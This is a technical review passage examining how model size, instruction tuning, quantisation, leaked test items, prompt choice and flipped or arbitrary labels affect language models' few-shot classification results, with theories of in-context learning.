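### Later training, rounding and leaked test items

Instruction tuning can outweigh a large difference in size. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou et al., 2022) reports that Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, scored 52.4% on MMLU. The largest GPT-3 model, a base model 58 times its size, scored 43.9%. The tuning data included many tasks with a fixed set of answers, so part of the lead may come from training on that format.

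Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, particularly affects applied studies because researchers with limited hardware often use it to run large models. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits. Quantisation can reduce accuracy somewhat, so quantising only the largest model can make the benefit of size look smaller. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and describes only the largest as quantised to 4 bits. The 8-billion-parameter model used 20 gigabytes of memory, which is consistent with 16-bit weights. The models also come from three different Llama releases.

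Test items that leaked into the training data can also distort comparisons of model size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* estimates that leakage raised Llama 3.1's scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, by 26 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 41 points for the 405-billion one. On HellaSwag, the estimate is between 14 and 15 points at every size. Leakage could therefore add 15 points to the apparent effect of size on BIG-Bench Hard, but almost nothing on HellaSwag.

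Comparing models on a single shared prompt is partly a matter of luck, because any one prompt will favour some of the models. EleutherAI tried a range of few-shot prompts for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and found almost no correlation between models in which prompts worked best. Averaged over the prompts, Babbage scored 69.4% and the larger Curie 67.4%, each with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The larger of two of EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo models also scored lower, with 56.5% at 2.7 billion parameters against 63.0% at 1.3 billion.

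### HELM

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) was the largest attempt to compare models from many developers under the same conditions. The Stanford team tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core tasks and measured calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy. Before HELM, published results covered only 17.9% of those tasks for the average model, often with different prompts. HELM raised that coverage to 96%.

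The core tasks include film-review sentiment, toxic-comment detection, yes-or-no questions about a passage and small real-world classification problems. Each prompt normally contained five examples from the task's training data, chosen so that the common labels appeared, and the same five were used for every test item and model. Liang and colleagues ran each task with three different sets of examples and up to 1,000 test items. With 1,000 items, a single accuracy near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 percentage points on either side.

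Accuracy rose reliably with size within a family, but size did not predict accuracy well on any task when all the models were considered together. Liang and colleagues ranked models by how often each one beat another on the same task. All ten models that won more than 55% of these comparisons had at least 50 billion parameters. Above that threshold, size mattered much less. TNLG v2, a base model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, ranked second for accuracy, and an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters and further training on human feedback ranked third.

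The threshold reflects the models of 2022 and the amount of text developers then used to train them. LLaMA-13B, which is far smaller than the threshold, appeared a few months later. The finding that performance improves reliably with size within a family, but that size predicts it poorly across families, is more likely to last because it follows from the confounds above.

Size also did not guarantee success on particular classification tasks. Many of the models did well on film reviews, but Meta's OPT with 175 billion parameters, one of the more accurate models overall, scored 50.1% on toxic comments, which is about chance.

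HELM measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Since accuracy rises with size within a family, calibration could improve or worsen with size depending on the task.

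HELM's scores depend partly on the conditions chosen as standard. OPT-175B scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when Liang and colleagues scored each ending separately without examples, and 30.2% when the prompt listed all the endings together after five examples. Testing every model in the same way removes differences between testers, but it can't make one format equally suitable for all models.

### Five applied studies

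Applied researchers usually ask whether a small model is good enough for a particular task. Five such studies from 2025 and 2026 include at least two model sizes from the same family, which avoids the worst of the problems above. Their tasks are much less familiar than the standard benchmarks.

- Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025), in *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification across sizes and tasks*, sorted short texts about mental health into safe, borderline and unsafe. They ran four Llama 3 models, all at 4 bits.
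- Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Drivel-ology*, tested Qwen3 models on what they call "nonsense with depth": remarks that seem absurd but carry a point, such as that of a speaker who admires Che Guevara's anti-capitalism and has therefore bought all his merchandise.
- Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, had models decide from an abstract whether an article belonged in a review of a class of drugs. They used 15 datasets and ran their open models at 4 bits.
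- Lee and colleagues classified 900 Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims by whether the comment spread the claim, corrected it or did neither.
- Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, had models predict whether a language has a given grammatical or phonetic feature, for 1,200 pairs of language and feature.

The table gives all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The measures differ between tasks, so scores can be compared only within a row.

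| Task and measure | Setting | 1B | 3B or 4B | 8B | 14B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional safety, accuracy | Zero-shot | 0.495 | 0.509 | 0.487 | | 0.661 |
| Emotional safety, accuracy | Nine examples | 0.803 | 0.780 | 0.806 | | 0.874 |
| Nonsense with depth: detection, accuracy | Zero-shot | | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.662 | |
| Nonsense with depth: type, weighted F1 | Zero-shot | | 0.432 | 0.380 | 0.476 | |
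| Nonsense with depth: meaning, accuracy | Zero-shot | | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.458 | |
| Biomedical articles, area under precision-recall curve | Zero-shot | | | 0.366 | | 0.376 |
| Biomedical articles, same measure | Three random examples | | | 0.351 | | 0.359 |
| Biomedical articles, same measure | Three similar examples | | | 0.495 | | 0.485 |
| Replies to misinformation, macro F1 | Zero-shot | | 0.36 | 0.42 | | 0.46 |
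| Language features, macro F1 | Zero-shot | | | 0.147 | | 0.465 |
| Language features, macro F1 | All evidence | | | 0.535 | | 0.909 |

Four of the studies include Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Moving from the smaller model to the larger changed the score by between −0.01 and +0.37. The models and measures differ between studies, but a spread this wide must come largely from the tasks and prompts.

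### Small differences between sizes

Proboszcz and Cichosz found no consistent effect of size. Their main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how well a model ranks relevant articles above irrelevant ones. A random ranking would score about 0.19 on average, the mean share of relevant articles in the 15 datasets. The two Llama models scored within 0.01 of each other in all three settings in the table. With similar examples, the 8-billion-parameter model ranked articles slightly better, while the 70-billion-parameter model did slightly better on accuracy, F1 and the other measures based on yes-or-no decisions.

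The choice of examples mattered far more than size. Both models did slightly worse with three random examples than with none. Choosing the three examples for their similarity to the article being classified raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.144 over random examples, and the 70-billion-parameter model's by 0.126. However, this selection uses a lot of labelled data. Over a whole test set, about 80% of the available labelled articles appeared in at least one prompt. A random forest, a conventional classifier, trained on the labelled articles scored 0.556, higher than any of the language models.

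A model's size label can be a poor guide to its performance. In the same study, the smaller and cheaper of two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano, beat GPT-4.1 mini on this measure in all 15 datasets, averaging 0.439 against 0.335. Nano also had higher accuracy and F1, so the result does not depend only on how the study turned token probabilities into a ranking. Proboszcz and Cichosz point out that the datasets are old enough to have been in any of the models' training text.

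On the Reddit comments, the 70-billion-parameter model's lead of 0.04 is close to the smallest difference detectable with 900 items. The average also combines opposite trends. As model size increased from 3 to 8 to 70 billion parameters, F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.45 to 0.60 on comments that correct the claim, but fell from 0.47 to 0.32 to 0.24 on comments that spread it.

The wording of the labels may explain the fall. The prompt described the second category as "spreads misinformation", but the annotators' definition was broader. For the claim that Donald Trump told Americans to drink bleach, it included ridicule and political humour. A model that applies the phrase literally will not put a joke about Trump in that category, and larger models may be better at applying it literally. Two closed Anthropic models showed a similar pattern with the general labels, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.42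 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50. Lee and colleagues similarly attribute this gap to how Sonnet handles the label, suggesting that safety training makes it less likely to label a comment as spreading misinformation. Sonnet refused to answer on only 5 of the 900 comments, so refusals account for very little of the gap.

Lee and colleagues also tried more specific labels for each claim, such as "outrage" and "endorse" for a claim about who owns California's water. With these labels, Sonnet beat Haiku on all three claims. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 8-billion one on two claims, but on the water claim it scored 0.43 against 0.53, because it found almost none of the comments that spread the claim. Changing the wording of the labels can therefore reverse which of two models scores higher. DistilBERT, a fine-tuned model with 67 million parameters, beat all the zero-shot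 models with a score of 0.59.

All three Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at detecting nonsense with depth when the instructions were in English. With Mandarin instructions, accuracy rose from 62.9% at 4 billion parameters to 78.8% at 8 billion, then fell to 71.8% at 14 billion. Changing the language of the instructions shifted the 8-billion model's accuracy by 14 points, more than any change in model size did with English instructions. Each score is an average over three prompt wordings, so an unlucky wording is a less likely explanation for these differences than in most studies.

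### Large differences between sizes

In another task with the same texts, the same three Qwen3 models had to pick the correct explanation of a remark from several options. When one option was "none of the above", accuracy rose from 6.0% to 26.8% to 45.8% across the models. Without that option, all three scored between 81% and 84%.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues interpret the rise as complex reasoning that emerges with size. But guessing would get 17% to 20%, so the smallest model's lower score means it was choosing wrong answers systematically. This is probably because "none of the above" was often correct and the model picked a plausible explanation instead. The results for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total, are consistent with this. It had the best score of all the models without the "none of the above" option, 86.8%, but only 15.5% with it, well below the 8-billion-parameter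 Qwen3 model. The rise with size may therefore come more from larger models choosing "none of the above" more readily than from their interpreting the remarks better.

The language-feature results are harder to explain away. The zero-shot prompt gave little more than the language's name, family and region. The full prompt added known features of the language that correlate with the target feature, and the target feature's values in related and nearby languages. These values work much like labelled examples, although the researchers chose them for what they reveal about one particular language. With the full prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.909 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.535.

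Some of that gap comes from the smaller model's trouble with a long and varied prompt. It scored higher, at 0.661, when the prompt left out the related languages and kept the nearby ones. Comparing each model's best score reduces the gap from 0.374 to 0.248. The smaller model's best score is still below the 0.770 it would have reached by always going with the majority of related languages. The full prompt included a count of how many of those languages have the feature.

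The 70-billion-parameter model did more than count which answer was most common among related or nearby languages. On about a tenth of the items, the majority of related languages and the majority of nearby ones disagreed. The model scored 0.893 on these items, while the best simple majority rule scored 0.538. Similar results did not require a model of that size. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, reached 0.893 over all the items with its best prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 0.900.

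A zero-shot macro F1 of 0.147 on this yes-or-no task is lower than guessing would normally give. The model may have almost always given the rarer answer, or the researchers may have been unable to use its outputs. The zero-shot gap of 0.318 may therefore exaggerate the difference in knowledge between the models. The 70-billion model did not show much knowledge either, since its score of 0.465 is well below the 0.653 from always giving the more common answer for each feature.

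On emotional safety, model size affected accuracy much more without examples than with them. Zero-shot accuracy was flat at about 50% from 1 to 8 billion parameters and rose to 66% at 70 billion. Nine examples, three for each label, raised the smallest model's accuracy to 80%, above the largest model's zero-shot accuracy. The few-shot gains, from the smallest model to the largest, were 31, 27, 32 and 21 percentage points. The smaller gain at 70 billion is consistent with a ceiling effect, because the examples removed between 55% and 63% of the errors at every size.

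A second task in the same study shows that few-shot examples can raise a model's average accuracy without enabling it to tell the categories apart. The models assigned unsafe texts to one of six kinds of harm. The 1-billion model went from 0% without examples to an average of 20.6% with them (the paper's text gives 17.6%, but the 20.6% in its table matches the individual scores). Almost all of this gain came from perfect accuracy on suicide and self-harm. Accuracy on the other five categories was between 0% and 13%, so the model was evidently giving the same answer nearly every time. The larger models did distinguish between categories, with few-shot averages of 48.6%, 67.2% and 73.5%.

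Larger models did not always do better, though. In a repeat of the test with more texts from three of the categories, the 3-billion-parameter model recognised 90% of the violent or hateful texts and the 8-billion model 64%. Pinzuti and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1-billion model, which then averaged 86% on those three categories, slightly ahead of the 70-billion model with examples.

### What may separate the tasks

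None of the five studies tested why larger models do better on some tasks and not on others, so any explanation is an inference from a few results. One explanation that fits most of these results is that a larger model can do better only if the prompt and the model's existing knowledge are together enough to determine the label.

The biomedical task seems to fail this condition. The experts had rejected articles for reasons such as the wrong population or study design, but the model was asked only whether the abstract came from a high-quality article on the topic. However well a model reads abstracts, it cannot tell from that prompt which populations a particular review team wanted. Past decisions on similar articles provide some of this information, and they helped both sizes by similar amounts. The Reddit labels have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since the prompt did not contain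 the annotators' definitions. The emotional-safety labels came from instructing GPT-3.5 to rewrite each post in a safe, a borderline and an unsafe version. A few examples may convey most of the content of those instructions, which would explain why even the smallest model improved so much.

Wang, Ng and colleagues found direct evidence that the prompt contained enough information to answer the language-feature items. They gave five students the full prompt for 180 of these items. The students averaged 0.963, and their majority answers scored 0.987. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.915 on the same items. The larger model was much better than the smaller one at extracting the answer from the prompt.

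Stored knowledge probably matters as well. In the Gopher results on fact-checking, size helped most when the prompt left out the evidence, but in the language-feature task the gap between sizes is wider with evidence than without. The kind of evidence may explain the difference. A passage about a factual claim often settles it in a sentence, so a small model can use it about as well as a large one. The evidence about a language comes from up to ten neighbours and several correlated features that may disagree, so the model also has to weigh them.

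This explanation suggests a cheap check before paying for a larger model, which is to give people the same prompt as the model and see how often they choose the intended labels. If people do well and a small model does badly, a larger model has room to improve on the small one. If people also do badly, better label definitions or more informative examples are more likely to help than a larger model, although a large model could still succeed through knowledge that the people lack.

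## Experiments that change the labels, and theories of why size matters

Examples can raise accuracy even if the model ignores which label goes with which input, because they also show which labels to choose from, what the inputs look like and where the answer goes. This may be enough for a model that already associates praise with the word "positive". Researchers call using examples this way task recognition, as distinct from task learning, in which the model works out from the pairs which inputs get which label.

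With correct labels, both lead to the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers change the labels in the examples but score the test items against the correct labels (or, with invented labels, against the rule in the examples). On a task with two labels, the expected accuracies are:

| Labels in the examples | Model that only recognises the task | Model that only learns from the pairs |
|---|---|---|
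| Correct | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| Random | Above 50% | About 50% |
| Flipped | Above 50% | Below 50% |
| Unrelated words, such as "foo" and "bar" | About 50% | Above 50% |

Real models can do some of both, so the question is how the mix changes with size.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples with randomly drawn labels and found that performance fell by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all models. The average drop was 2.6 points of macro F1 on classification and 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions.

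Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most configurations. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models chose the most probable label in the usual way. Examples with only inputs or only labels worked no better overall than no examples. The models evidently used the examples to identify the possible labels, the type of text and the format, and relied on their training for the rest.

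The paper reports this result for six models, which it counts as 12 because each was scored with two methods. The usual method compares the probabilities of the labels, and the other compares the probabilities of the input given each label. Only GPT-3 had more than 13 billion parameters, and Min and colleagues ran it on only three classification datasets. With the usual method, three of the smaller models were no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. The study is therefore good evidence for task recognition, but weak evidence about how it changes with size.

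Some results differed from the average. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news, and nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. MetaICL, a 774-million-parameter model trained further on few-shot prompts, lost less than one point with random labels. Training can therefore change how much a model depends on the labels without changing its size.

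### Flipped labels

A complete flip is a harder test than random labels because the examples then consistently teach the opposite rule. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tried this on models from five families. Here is an invented prompt in their format, shortened from 32 examples to two:

```
Input: a warm and very funny script
Output: Negative Sentiment

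Input: the plot goes nowhere
Output: Positive Sentiment

Input: i would happily sit through it again
Output:
```

The last review is favourable, so only "Positive Sentiment" counts as correct. A model that goes by the meaning of the labels gives this answer and scores well above 50% over many such prompts. A model that cannot do the task, or that the contradiction reduces to guessing, scores about 50%. To score far below 50%, a model has to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones and then reverse the labels, and only the examples could have led it to reverse them. (An output that is neither label also counts as wrong, but this happened only occasionally, mostly with small models.)

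OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy with correct labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. If a model with accuracy *a* reverses its answer on a share *f* of the items, its accuracy becomes *a* − *f*(2*a* − 1), so these scores imply that the model followed the flipped rule on about 84% of the items. Wei and Zhou (2023), in a blog post also called *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, attribute the same drop to a different OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, so one of the two names is presumably a mistake.

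The accuracy of smaller models in the same families changed little and often stayed above 50% even with every label flipped. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override the meaning of labels emerges with size. However, OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT models (the instruction-tuned series that includes text-davinci-002) or its Codex models (trained on code), so the researchers assumed their order by size. The cleanest comparison is within PaLM, whose three base models share their training data and differ only in size. The lowest accuracy among these models with flipped labels was 31%.

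GPT-3 does not fit a simple size threshold. The accuracy of its largest model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell to chance but not below. The researchers therefore group it with the "small" models, which makes the claim about size partly circular. The task also matters, since accuracy fell at every size in every family when the labels were "subjective" and "objective". The researchers don't know why, but models may associate these words less firmly with particular kinds of sentence than they do "positive" and "negative".

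### Labels without meaning

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", whose meanings neither help with the task nor contradict the examples. Accuracy generally fell more for small models than for large ones, although the largest GPT-3 model was again an exception, with some of the biggest drops among the GPT-3 models. On RTE, the text-implication task, PaLM stayed around chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but was well above it at 540 billion. The two smaller Codex models were also at chance, while the largest scored over 80%. On hate speech, PaLM's sharp improvement came at a smaller size, between 8 and 62 billion parameters. On easier tasks such as classifying film reviews, even small models did better than chance.

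A side experiment shows how well small models can learn arbitrary labels on an easy task. The researchers labelled short passages from two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, as "foo" or "bar". The table lists the InstructGPT models from smallest to largest, assuming their names reflect their sizes.

| Source of examples and test items | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
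|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from SST-2 | 80% | 91% | 94% | 93% |
| Examples SST-2, test Rotten Tomatoes | 54% | 63% | 90% | 93% |
| Examples Rotten Tomatoes, test SST-2 | 44% | 61% | 90% | 92% |

The smallest model learned the labels well enough to score 80%, but its accuracy fell to about chance when the test reviews came from the other collection. The two larger models lost at most 4 points. With 100 test items per score, a drop of 26 points or more is well beyond sampling error. The small models may have learned something specific to one collection, while the larger ones may have connected the labels to sentiment in general.

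Models also learn new labels more easily than they override the meanings of familiar ones. On SST-2, text-curie-001 learned to use "foo" and "bar" as labels almost perfectly, but it scored 74 points lower when the original labels were flipped.

When the labels had no meaning, raising the number of examples per label from 2 to 16 helped the larger models in each family more than the smaller ones. The researchers tested PaLM, Codex and the three smaller GPT-3 models, but left out the largest GPT-3 model and all of InstructGPT because of cost. The experiment varied the number of examples, so it does not show whether larger models also gain more from well-chosen ones.

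Size did not help with every arbitrary rule. In another test, the model had to classify lists of numbers by an unstated linear formula. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. But all three PaLM models managed lists of up to eight numbers about equally well, even though the largest has 68 times as many parameters as the smallest.

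### The effect of instruction tuning

Flan-PaLM is the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, so comparing the two at the same size isolates the effect of tuning. With "foo" and "bar" as the labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat its base model by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter base model. The effect varied by task, with the tuned model scoring 28 points higher on film reviews but 23 points lower on classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

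With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens task learning, but strengthens reliance on label meaning more. That may also contribute to the smaller few-shot gains of large instruction-tuned models. Tuning doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned and followed flipped labels more than any PaLM model did. The effect probably depends on which strategies work on the tuning data. Flan-PaLM was tuned on tasks with ordinary, meaningful labels, so relying on their meaning was always a good strategy.

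### Reconciling the two results

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured task recognition and task learning side by side. They used 16 classification datasets and models from three families: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion). They define pure task recognition as a prediction that depends on the example inputs and the example labels, but not on which goes with which:

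p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x is the new input, y its label, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and labels of the examples. Random labels measure task recognition, since the pairing of inputs with labels then carries no information. To measure task learning, the researchers used numbers as labels, removed all description of the task and randomly reassigned the numbers to the classes for every prompt, so that a model could not benefit from associating 0 with "negative".

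Accuracy with random labels was above guessing even for the smallest models. With eight examples, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points and the OPT model of the same size by about 5. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew or the number of examples increased. Accuracy with numbers as labels rose with both model size and the number of examples, more steeply for sentiment than for deciding whether one text implies another. With 32 examples, the largest models did better with correctly paired numbers than with randomly assigned real labels.

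This largely reconciles the earlier results. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters and 16 examples. In that range, recognition accounts for most of the accuracy, so random labels do little harm. Wei and colleagues went up to 540 billion parameters and 32 examples, where learning from the pairs contributes much more. Pan and colleagues found that the gap between correct and random labels is small for small models with few examples and widens as either the model size or the number of examples grows.

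Neither random labels nor numbers as labels completely separate recognition from learning. Random labels can mislead a model that learns from the pairs, so flat accuracy in large models might reflect better recognition offset by more harm from wrong labels. With numbers as labels, a model may learn that 0 goes with complaints and then use the concept of sentiment it already had, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge could count as an advanced form of recognition. Their tables for single datasets repeat the same figures under different dataset names, so only the averages are usable.

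Results for the largest GPT-3 model differ between the studies. Pan and colleagues found that with 16 examples the model did as well with numbers as with the real labels, whereas Wei and colleagues found that it did much worse with "foo" and "bar" on many tasks. The studies used different datasets, prompts and labels, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

### Newer and smaller models

Later tests mostly confirm the trend within a model family, but they do not confirm a fixed size at which the ability appears. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, repeated the flipped-label test on Llama models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, with 16 examples and 1,000 test prompts per dataset. The larger models did better with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. This pattern held for both base and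 chat models and was at least as strong in the base models.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that models this small cannot learn flipped labels from the examples in a prompt. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts predictions that match both the correct label and the flipped one, and because the two always differ, it would be zero for a model of any size.

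The accuracies are more informative. With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on SST-2 with correct labels and 47.4%, about chance, with flipped ones. The largest GPT-3 model had also fallen to about chance, but it had more than 20 times as many parameters and was given four times as many examples. On sentiment tasks, flipping the labels lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points with one example and by more than 40 with eight. Accuracy could well fall below chance with 32 examples, but Krishna Kumar tested no more than eight.

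The same model showed task recognition when detecting duplicate questions. It scored 40.6% without examples, 78.4% with eight correctly labeled examples and 71.6% with eight whose labels were flipped. Examples with every label wrong therefore produced about four fifths of the gain from correct ones.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters can also learn flipped labels. It compares transformers, the standard design for language models, with state-space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text, and with hybrids of the two. All of them learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the given text. Models with attention gained the most from additional examples.

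In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn labels such as "foo" and "bar". They copied internal activations between prompts that differed in one place and measured how the answer changed. In these models, attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) store the class of each example sentence at the position of the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new input, other heads find the positions where the stored class matches the input's class and copy the labels from them.

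Replacing one of six example sentences with a sentence of the other class, while keeping the original label, cut the odds of the right answer by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the odds by only 8%. This is direct evidence that the pairing of sentences with labels matters. Gao and Gao found the same components at four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in one family. When the labels were meaningful words, the examples influenced the answer through these components, while word meaning influenced it through other parts of the model. Some attention heads also suppressed word meaning, more strongly in the models that followed flipped labels more.

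*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines the same two terms differently. Recognition means scoring the label words above all other words, and learning means scoring the right label above the wrong ones. A model could favor the right label from prior knowledge alone, so the paper's finding that "learning" appears in earlier layers than "recognition" is not direct evidence about Pan and colleagues' distinction.

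### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer a theory of task recognition. They assume that every training document follows a hidden "concept", such as the conventions of a short biography. To predict the next word, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt with examples, it does the same and infers which concept the examples share. Its prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

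p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

A calculation with two possible tasks shows how this affects the few-shot gain. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, and the task is either to classify their sentiment or to do something unrelated. Each example is three times as likely under the sentiment task as under the other, so each one triples the odds that the task is sentiment. The model chooses each task in proportion to its probability, and gets 90% of the answers right when it classifies sentiment and 50% when it does the other task.

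| | Weaker prior | Stronger prior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of sentiment without examples | 20% | 80% |
| Odds without examples | 0.25 | 4 |
| Odds after two examples (times 9) | 2.25 | 36 |
| Probability of sentiment after two examples | 69% | 97% |
| Zero-shot accuracy | 58% | 82% |
| Accuracy with two examples | 78% | 89% |
| **Few-shot gain** | 20 points | 7 points |

Both models receive the same evidence, but the one with the stronger prior has less uncertainty to remove, so it gains a third as much and still ends up more accurate.

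The same reasoning applies to flipped labels if the second task is "sentiment with the labels reversed". A stronger prior for the normal meaning should make a model harder to flip, but larger models flipped more easily. The theory can explain this only if larger models also get more evidence from each example. Say a small model gives the reversed task a prior probability of 1%, and each flipped example multiplies the odds of that task by 1.1. After 32 examples, the odds are 1.1³²/99, or 0.21, so the model keeps the normal meaning. A large model starts at 0.1%, but each example multiplies the odds by 1.5. It switches after 18 examples, and after 32 the odds are about 430 to 1.

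Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the model's prediction approaches the best possible one. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- A hidden Markov model, a simple random process with unobserved states, generates the text for each concept.
- The language model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly.
- The task in the prompt is one of the concepts from training.
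- Each example carries enough information about the task to outweigh the confusion from joining unrelated examples together, which rarely happens in ordinary text.

The theory fits the finding that random labels do little harm, since the inputs and format are also evidence about the task. It also allows for cases in which a few examples do worse than none, because the joins between examples are unnatural. It less easily explains results with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", because the task is not among the concepts the model knows unless the training text taught it a general one, such as sorting items under arbitrary names. In-context learning failed when small models were tested on new concepts in an artificial language.

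Size plays no part in the theory, because a model that has learned its training distribution exactly cannot improve with more parameters. In the artificial-language experiments, however, accuracy with 64 examples rose with size, from 60.2% for a transformer with 29 million parameters to 81.2% with 85 million and 84.7% with 115 million. The two larger models predicted ordinary text equally well, so the difference between them, if it is more than noise, must come from something other than better prediction. An older type of network, the LSTM, reached 95.8% with 28 million parameters, so architecture mattered more than size here. Xie and colleagues leave the effect of size an open question.

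Researchers also dispute whether language models are Bayesian at all. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which requires a learner's current prediction to equal the average prediction it expects to make after the next observation. A Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the observations carries no information. The objection is weaker against this theory, in which the model does not treat the examples as interchangeable.

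### Larger models as users of more features

Shi and colleagues include model size directly in their theory. They study which input features each of two highly simplified models uses.

In the first, the label is a number, a weighted sum of the input's features, and the model has a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step. Its size is the rank r of its attention matrix, roughly the number of independent features it can use. The researchers prove that the best model of rank r keeps the r features that vary most and drops the rest. After long training prompts, its average squared error on a prompt with M examples is approximately

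U + [(r + 1)S + rU + rσ²] / M

where S is the strength of the signal in the features it keeps, U the strength in those it drops, and σ² the amount of random noise in the labels. A larger model misses less of the signal, so U is smaller. But it also has more features to estimate from the same few examples, so the part in brackets is larger.

A larger model can do better or worse than a smaller one, depending on how many features the task needs. Suppose there are 16 examples, a total signal of 1 and label noise of 0.5. If the whole signal lies in the two strongest features, a model of rank 2 has an error of 0.25 and a model of rank 6 has an error of 0.63, because the larger model's four additional features contribute only noise. If the signal is spread evenly over six features, the larger model's error is still 0.63, but the smaller model misses two thirds of the signal and has an error of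 0.88.

The formula also implies that extra examples help larger models more, as Wei and colleagues found with meaningless labels. In the case with two useful features, going from 16 to 64 examples lowers the error by 0.19 at rank 2 and by 0.47 at rank 6.

The second simplified model classifies inputs by whether two hidden features agree, and its size is the number of attention heads. Again, the smaller model covers only the important features and the larger one covers them all. With 4 important features out of 64, noise in the inputs affects the smaller model 3/7 as much as the larger one, by the measure in the paper's theorem. In both settings, the smaller model is more robust only if the larger one learned irrelevant features from the training data and the prompt also contains noise.

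To test the theory on real models, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to film reviews. In its final layer, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both the review and the added sentences. This agrees with the theory, but the test compares only two models and does not show that the extra attention caused errors.

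However, the theory's account of random label noise does not extend to flipping every label, which is the result it was meant to explain. In the regression model, the prediction is proportional to the example labels, so reversing them all reverses the prediction at every size. In the model with several heads, the best solution consists of pairs of heads with opposite signs, and reversing all the labels leaves the output unchanged at every size. Neither model associates labels with a meaning before it sees the examples, so there is no prior meaning for the examples to override. An explanation of the flipped-label results would need to include that prior meaning, as the Bayesian account can, and also show why larger models get more evidence from each example.

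## The finding that larger models benefit more from better examples

If larger models learn more from the examples in their prompts, they should gain more from well-chosen ones. The claim that they do comes from *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which tests a selection method on the PaLM models with 62 and 540 billion parameters. Averaged over 15 tasks, the selected examples raised accuracy above the zero-shot level by 2.8 points for the smaller model and 5.6 points for the larger. Randomly picked examples gave about three quarters of each gain, so selection itself added 0.6 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger. The difference between 0.6 and 1.3 is about as large as its standard error.

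### How the method selects examples

Wan and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where labelled examples are expensive or don't exist yet, so the model labels its own:

1. The researchers draw 64 inputs at random from the task's test set, without their labels.
2. The model classifies each input zero-shot. The input and the label that the model found most probable form a candidate example.
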